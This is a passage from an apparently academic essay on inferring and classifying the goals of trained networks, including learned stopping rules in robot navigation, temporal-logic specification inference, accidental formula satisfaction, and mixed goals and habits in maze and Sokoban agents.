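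Networks that predict behaviour can represent targets too. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) examines a sequence model trained on recorded behaviour without subgoal labels. Simple classifiers could still identify the current subgoal from the model's activations with modest accuracy, which rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network. This does not test what makes the model move on to the next subgoal.

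Research on robots that search for objects has dealt with stopping more directly, because the robot has to declare that it has finished. In *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (2023), an episode counts as a success only if the agent chooses the action "Done" while the object is in view and less than 1.5 metres away. A separate model decides when to choose it. *Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation* (2022) found that misuse of this action was one of the main causes of failure, and also moved the decision to a separate module.

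Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a learned ending rule. It also shows that a network can learn to reach a target without learning to recognise that it has arrived. But the designers built this separation between reaching and recognising into the system. "Done" also usually ends the episode, so we can't tell from a correct declaration whether the robot would have stayed beside the object.

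### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Other methods infer a formula, an automaton or a set of mental states from what an agent does. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) and *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) infer temporal formulas from demonstrations. In *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023), Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues infer which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing. They note that earlier methods assumed a goal is a condition on a single final state, which excludes maintenance and avoidance goals.

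Two more recent methods apply to trained policies. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) look for a formula that is true of desirable policies and false of undesirable ones. In one example, the formula could require at least a 90% probability that the agent gets coffee and takes it to the office, and at least a 90% probability that it never touches a decoration. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from a policy when they know which events each state represents. Their 2026 method has to learn the events as well.

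| Method | What it needs | Goals it can find |
|---|---|---|
| *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* | demonstrations | combinations of "always", "eventually" and a required order |
| *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* | demonstrations labelled acceptable or not | the same |
| Pereira and colleagues | a model of the environment and a list of candidates | any temporal formula on the list |
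| Roy and colleagues | models of desirable and undesirable policies | LTL conditions with probability thresholds, up to a size limit |
| Shehab and colleagues | a model of the environment, the policy and a limit on the machine's size | any reward machine up to that limit |
| Doering and colleagues | movements, and true beliefs and desires for training | reaching one destination per episode |

When several goals fit the behaviour, the goal type that a method infers can depend on its bias towards simple formulas. Suppose a network always goes to one target, and the observer models it as staying there forever after the episode ends. Then ◇(at target), ◇□(at target) and □◇(at target) are all true. A search for the shortest formula, like that of Roy and colleagues, would return ◇(at target), an achievement goal.

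Shehab and colleagues look for the machine with the fewest states. One state is enough here, because before the first arrival the network's actions depend only on where it is. A one-state machine cannot record that the agent has already visited the target, so it cannot reward only the first visit. Taken literally, it rewards being at the target, which is closer to maintenance or maximising. The two methods would assign different goal types to the same network, because one counts symbols in a formula and the other counts states in a machine.

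A preference for strict formulas can make an accidental pattern look like an avoidance goal. When demonstrations fit two formulas, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* assigns a higher likelihood to the more restrictive one. If the observer is considering the north corridor as a possible condition, and no demonstration happens to pass through it, this preference favours a formula that forbids the corridor. One acceptable run through the corridor would correct the mistake.

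Doering and colleagues assume much more about the agent. Each simulated pedestrian has a preferred category of place, believes that some places are closed, and walks to one of 24 places by a nearly shortest path. Its beliefs don't change during the walk. The pedestrian can have only an achievement goal, which it can satisfy only by reaching its destination.

The inference network also learned from the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which the simulation supplies. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs and desires are not well defined if behaviour does not have a BDI structure. Their method can therefore help predict an agent that has such a structure, but it can't show that a trained network has one.

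### Satisfying a formula by accident

Even when a formula is true of everything a network does, part of it may have had no influence. In Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square at some point after any visit to an "act" square. The formula is

◇*goal* ∧ □¬*hole* ∧ □(*act* → ◇*reset*).

Two paths of eight moves satisfy the formula. One visits "act" and later "reset". The other never visits "act", so the third condition never requires it to visit "reset". To distinguish them, Bacchiani asks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible, which would reduce the third condition to □¬*act*. The first path fails this test. The second passes, which means that the reset rule never affected it.

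An observer who attributes goals to networks needs a similar check. A robot that has never entered a pit may have an avoidance goal, or its usual route may not go near a pit. Putting a pit on the shortest path would help distinguish these explanations. So would giving the robot a reason to cross the pit, since a robot with a strict avoidance goal should refuse however strong the reason.

Training a second network without the rule and comparing the two can give a misleading answer about whether the rule mattered. Bacchiani proves that the objectives with and without a condition can share perfect solutions. The two networks may then differ only because training settled on different, equally good solutions, or they may behave identically even though the condition was part of one network's reward.

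### No goal base, mixed types and habits

A trained network may have no goal base. It has activations and weights, and nobody has to write a goal entry into them that an operator could inspect or delete. A maze network may therefore not have goals under the 2008 definition by van Riemsdijk and colleagues.

The goal types can still describe behaviour. Calling a learned goal a maintenance goal can mean that, in a stated range of situations, the network restores a certain condition when something disturbs it. Researchers can test this claim about what the network would do without finding a stored symbol. The rockfall that distinguishes a fixed-route rover from one with a stored goal is such a test.

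The drawback of this reply is that a description of behaviour gives no assurance about situations outside the tested range. By contrast, a programmer who reads a DROP rule knows that it applies whenever the agent has the relevant belief, even in situations that nobody has tried. An operator who has only the description also has nothing to edit, unless someone finds a part of the network that controls the behaviour, as Mini and colleagues partly did for the position of the cheese.

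A network may also mix types of goal, or switch targets between contexts. One network was trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path.

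Programmed agents also switch between goals, and closeness to the cheese works much like the trigger of a BDI goal. A classification can therefore include conditions, such as "pursues the cheese when it is near", and give a goal type for each context. But this only helps if there are few contexts. If every maze needed its own entry, the classification would just list what the network had done, and we couldn't use it to predict what the network would do next.

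Habits are harder to rule out. A network that has learned to move up and to the right will reach the corner in many mazes without representing the corner as a target. Editing the network's activations often sent the agent to a new location, which is evidence against a pure habit. But the edits worked less well the further the new location was from the path to the top-right corner, and in some mazes the unedited network reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The network's behaviour seems to combine pursuit of a target with habit.

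The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues is another example, as it generally takes shorter paths, which looks like a goal of saving moves. The preference arises because a shorter path connects the box and the target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. The researchers could exploit this timing to make the network choose the longer of two paths. "Prefers short paths" describes the network's ordinary behaviour well but would not have predicted this result.

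A goal type therefore explains more than a habit if it better predicts what a network does in new situations. Researchers could fit both descriptions to a network's responses to some disturbances and compare their predictions for others, as Brown and Young did with preferences between objects. For a memoryless maze network, the habit might be "repeat the usual move on each square", and the goal might be to be at the target. Both predict that the network will return to the target after being pushed back along its usual route. If researchers close that route and open a new one, only the goal predicts that the network will still reach the target.
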